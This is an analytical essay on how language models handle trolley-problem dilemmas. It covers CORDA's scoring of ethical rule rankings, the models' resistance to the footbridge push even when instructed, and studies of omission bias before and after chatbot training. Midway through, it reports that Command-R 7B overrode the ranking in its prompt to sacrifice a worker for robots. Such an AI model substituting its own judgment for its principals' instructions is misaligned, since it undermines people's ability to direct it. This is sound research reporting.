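Each prompt lists only the rules that apply to the beings in the story. On the footbridge, the Utility ranking therefore contains only the rule to minimise the number of people harmed, and a model that obeys it has to push. The Dual-Process ranking forbids the push but permits pulling the lever, which Singh and colleagues treat as indirect harm. It therefore requires the same two verdicts that most people give.

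The researchers also stated in the prompt what happens if the model does nothing, and listed the possible actions in random order. They asked for an urgent decision in one version and a reflective one in another. They sampled ten answers to each version, plus one with sampling randomness turned off, and counted a refusal as doing nothing.

Rosen and colleagues score the answers by rating compliance with each rule from 0 to 1 and taking a weighted average. In their worked example, the lowest rule has a weight of 1 and the rule above it 200. A third rule on top would have a weight of 20,200. With these weights, improving compliance with a higher rule by one percentage point adds more to the score than perfect compliance with every rule below it.

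Under the Dual-Process ranking, the footbridge score is

score = (200 × A + B) / 201

where A is compliance with the ban on personal harm and B is compliance with the rule to minimise harm. In an invented example, a model pushes the man in 3 of 10 answers. It obeys the ban in the other 7, so A is 0.7. Rosen and colleagues measure harm as the number of deaths divided by five. The average here is 3.8 deaths, which gives 0.76, so B is 1 − 0.76, or 0.24. The score is (140 + 0.24) / 201, or about 0.70. Under the Utility ranking, where only B counts, the same answers score 0.24.

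| Invented answers on the footbridge | Dual-Process score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Never pushes | 0.995 | 0 |
| Pushes half the time | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Always pushes | 0.004 | 0.80 |

A perfectly obedient model scores 0.995 under the Dual-Process ranking but only 0.80 under Utility, because somebody dies whatever the model does. Even a model that chose at random would score higher under Dual-Process. This affects how to interpret one of CORDA's main results, that nine of the ten models scored highest under Dual-Process when given no instructions. Singh and colleagues call this a strong deontological default, but they warn that scores under different rankings aren't comparable. The actions the models chose are better evidence of such a default than their scores are.

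### The lever, the push, the lifeboat and the transplant

All ten models pulled the lever in over 90% of runs. On the footbridge, nine of the ten chose inaction in over half of runs, even under a Utility ranking that required the push. Singh and colleagues give the exact shares only in a chart, but these figures imply that each of the nine pushed the man less often than it pulled the lever, by more than 40 percentage points.

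Refusals can't explain much of this, since nine of the models refused fewer than 2.6% of prompts across the benchmark. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, refused 19.0%. Chance is a bigger concern for any model near 50%, because with only ten or twenty answers, a share of 55% or 60% is hard to distinguish from an even split.

Two other stories also involve sacrificing one person to save five. In the lifeboat case, saving the five requires throwing someone out of an overcrowded boat. In the transplant case, it requires a surgeon to kill a healthy patient for his organs. Under the Utility ranking, compliance fell sharply in both cases, and most models let the five patients die.

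The models did follow rankings in many other dilemmas, so their failure on the footbridge isn't a general inability to do so. Singh and colleagues compared each model's usual action with the one that each ranking required. Instructions corrected the model's choice in 47% to 60% of combinations of dilemma and ranking, depending on the model, and failed to correct a wrong choice in another 14.0% to 27.4%. These uncorrected errors were most common in medical dilemmas, at 31.0%.

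It also can't come from confusion about what utilitarianism requires, which is a danger when a prompt only names the theory. In *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), 14 models answered 27 trolley problems under different ethical instructions. In a dilemma involving five lobsters, they answered yes 41% of the time by default but 29% when told to answer as utilitarians. A utilitarian still has to decide how much a lobster's life counts. To follow the rule in CORDA's footbridge case, a model only has to compare one person with five.

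An instruction had more effect in the opposite direction in the study by Engel and colleagues, where o3-mini accepted the push until it was told to treat human dignity as an absolute limit. It may be easier to persuade a model to reject a killing than to accept one, but the comparison is only suggestive because the study used a different model and an altered footbridge story.

### No single feature fits all four cases

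Singh and colleagues describe the four cases as a gradient, in which compliance falls as the action becomes more direct and physically intimate. This fits the difference between the lever and the push. It doesn't explain why compliance should be lower in the lifeboat than on the footbridge, since throwing someone out of a boat is no more intimate than shoving him off a bridge. The cases also differ in the features that philosophers and psychologists have tried to separate:

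| Case | Harm as a means | Shove or throw | Contact | Redirects an existing threat | Obeyed the rule to minimise harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | No | Yes | All ten models, over 90% of runs |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Nine models, under half of runs |
| Lifeboat | Arguably not | Yes | Yes | No | Collapsed |
| Transplant | Yes | No | Yes | No | Collapsed |

If the models refused only when harm was used as a means, they should have complied in the lifeboat case. By Thomson's test, the person thrown overboard is not a means, because the danger comes from his weight and the others would be just as safe if he vanished before anyone touched him. Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine is less clear-cut, since the agent deliberately does something to this person to save the rest. But even on that reading, the lifeboat case is no worse than the footbridge.

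If the models objected only to pushing someone, they should have complied in the transplant case. A surgeon's scalpel is a rigid object moved by his muscles, so the operation technically involves personal force, but it is very different from the push that Greene and colleagues tested with hands and a pole. The patient's death is strictly a means of saving the other five, who die without his organs.

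The switch is the only one of the four cases without physical contact. It is also the only one that redirects an existing threat, unless one accepts Thomson's view that the push does this too, by turning the threat from five people onto one. Neither difference explains why the models complied even less in the lifeboat and transplant cases than in the footbridge case. Contact is also an unlikely explanation if models resemble people, who hardly distinguished between pushing by hand and pushing with a pole.

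The lifeboat result is also surprising because the two Stanford studies found that GPT-4 and other early chat models were more willing to accept harm that would have happened anyway. In the usual lifeboat story, the whole boat will sink if nobody acts, so the victim would drown regardless. If CORDA's version has the same structure, the sacrifice should have been easier to accept.

Several objections could combine, with force mattering in the lifeboat, using someone as a means mattering in the transplant, and both mattering on the footbridge. But then the footbridge should have been the hardest of the three, unless the other two raise further objections. The transplant clearly does, because a surgeon has duties to his patient, and the footbridge case was introduced partly to remove such duties. Because the four stories differ in so many ways, comparing them can rule out some simple rules but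 can't identify the right one.

### Safety training as an explanation

Singh and colleagues suggest that the models are avoiding answers associated with harm rather than applying a moral principle. During post-training, developers reward some answers and penalise others, and a model may learn that harmful-sounding answers receive low rewards. It would then avoid saying that it pushes a man, throws someone overboard or removes a patient's organs, even when the prompt requires it. "Pull the lever" sounds harmless enough to avoid the penalty. This explanation resembles the idea that Delphi rejected the push because of its violent wording, but it also proposes where the aversion came from.

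The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. All ten models had been through post-training, and the researchers did not compare any of them with an earlier version. They also had no independent measure of how harmful each answer looks. Without one, almost any ranking of the cases by compliance would fit the explanation, because whichever case the models resisted most could count as the most harmful-looking. In a fairer test, people would rate the wording of the actions in advance, and the researchers would then check whether those ratings predict which actions the models refuse to choose.

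One of CORDA's examples doesn't fit the explanation well. In a high-rise fire, a model can save four prototype robots by pushing a maintenance worker off a ledge. Cohere's Command-R 7B chose to push him, claiming that the robots could help rescue people later, although the Utility ranking in its prompt ranked harm to people as worse than harm to robots. Neither obedience to the ranking nor an aversion to violent answers would produce this choice. This is only one answer, from the model with the highest rate of uncorrected errors, but it shows that the aversion isn't reliable.

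Delphi is a more serious counterexample. Its developers trained it to predict crowdworkers' moral judgments, and it accepted diverting the trolley but rejected pushing the man. A model can therefore give both verdicts without being trained as a chatbot to decline harmful requests, perhaps because the human judgments it learns from already follow this pattern. Such safety training might still strengthen the objection to pushing, or make it harder to override with an instruction.

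### Omission bias before and after chatbot training

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared versions of a model with and without chatbot training. They studied omission bias across a range of dilemmas rather than the difference between the switch and the push.

The first experiment compared 285 people, chosen to represent the US population, with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. It used 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and whistle-blowing, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that this happened whether or not the action would break a moral rule.

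The effect was large in questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job that you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing.

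Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 participants, found the same preference for inaction and a separate bias towards the word "no". For example, if a roommate needed help during an important call, models often answered "no" whether they were asked about leaving the call or staying on it. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the average difference between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

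In the last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1:

- The pretrained version, which had only learned to predict text, showed neither bias.
- Centaur, the version trained further on psychology experiments, also showed neither.
- The chat version showed both biases strongly.

Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from training models to be chatbots. The Centaur result strengthens this conclusion because it shows that further training doesn't automatically produce the biases. The pretrained version is a weaker comparison. It continues a text instead of answering a question, so it might split its answers evenly, and appear unbiased, because it hasn't processed the dilemma properly.

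This supports part of Singh and colleagues' explanation, since chatbot training can make a model more reluctant to recommend action. But that training also teaches a model to follow instructions, keep to a format and sound helpful, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of safety training. It also covers only one model family. In Samway and colleagues' driving dilemmas, by contrast, post-training usually made models give more weight to the number of lives at stake. To show that post-training creates or widens the gap between the switch and footbridge cases, a researcher would have to test the same model on both before and after that training.

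### Reversing what happens by default

A model that recommends doing nothing may have an omission bias, or it may prefer the outcome of doing nothing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *OMIT the Action* by asking about the same two outcomes twice and reversing which one would happen by default.

In one scenario, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that favours ending the deer's suffering should answer yes and then no, and one that favours keeping the deer alive should answer the reverse. Answering no both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission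 bias, and two yeses as the opposite, action bias.

The researchers began with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from the existing MoralChoice collection and had GPT-5 rewrite them in pairs. Another model then answered the pairs while playing five philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept the 218 pairs on which at least two of the five consistently favoured opposite outcomes.

| Model | No to both (omission bias) | Yes to both (action bias) | Same outcome both times |
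|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

In each of the three families tested at two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the rate was 27.4% with 9 billion parameters and 16.5% with 27 billion. The absolute rates depend heavily on the choice of dilemmas. The eight models in the main experiment averaged 30% on the selected pairs, but about 17% on a random sample of all usable pairs.

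Asking the eight models to think step by step reduced their average omission bias from 30.0% to 14.0%, but more than doubled their action bias, from 6.2% to 14.3%. Asking instead for a tentative answer and then the best case against it raised omission bias to 40.4%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model tends to choose inaction when uncertain, and may then reason only to defend that first answer. Reasoning could therefore also change how often a model says yes in a trolley case by changing its willingness to act.

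In both versions of every OMIT scenario, "no" means doing nothing, so a model that simply favours the word "no" would receive the same score as one that favours inaction. This flaw in the measure matters given Cheung and colleagues' results. Adding versions in which "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would separate the two biases.

### Why omission bias cannot create the gap

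Pulling the lever and pushing the man are both acts, and in both cases the alternative is to do nothing while five people die. A bias against acting, however strong, would therefore count equally against both and would not by itself make a model judge pushing the man worse than pulling the lever.

If a model objects more strongly to some acts than to others, something about those acts, such as force, using a person as a means, or violent wording, would have to explain the difference. Calling the rejection of the push "omission bias" would not explain it.

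Omission bias can still widen an existing gap. If the bias is a general reluctance to act, Huang's formula for yes-or-no answers shows how. In the invented example below, this reluctance subtracts 0.3 from the model's stance, and the term that sets how gradually the answer changes is 0.1.

| Stance on switch and push | Without reluctance: switch / push | Gap | With reluctance: switch / push | Gap |
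|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 100% / 100% | 0 points | 95% / 95% | 0 points |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 100% / 73% | 27 points | 95% / 12% | 83 points |

If the model already favours pushing the man less than diverting the trolley, a general reluctance to act turns a modest gap between the two into a large one. It creates no gap if the model has the same stance on both acts. Some of the resistance to pushing in CORDA could have arisen this way. Chatbot training might then widen the gap by making the model less willing to act in general, even if it taught the model nothing about pushing.

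However, results for models tested by more than one team suggest that omission bias isn't the main influence. Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B answered no to both versions of 27% to 55% of OMIT's dilemmas, yet all three pulled the lever over 90% of the time in CORDA, though the instruction to minimise harm may have raised that figure. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are a better comparison, because Himmelreich gave them the switch and footbridge cases without that instruction. When the cases were described in full, both models had a gap of 100 points between the two, although GPT-4o-mini's rate of omission bias in OMIT was more than seven times GPT-4o's.
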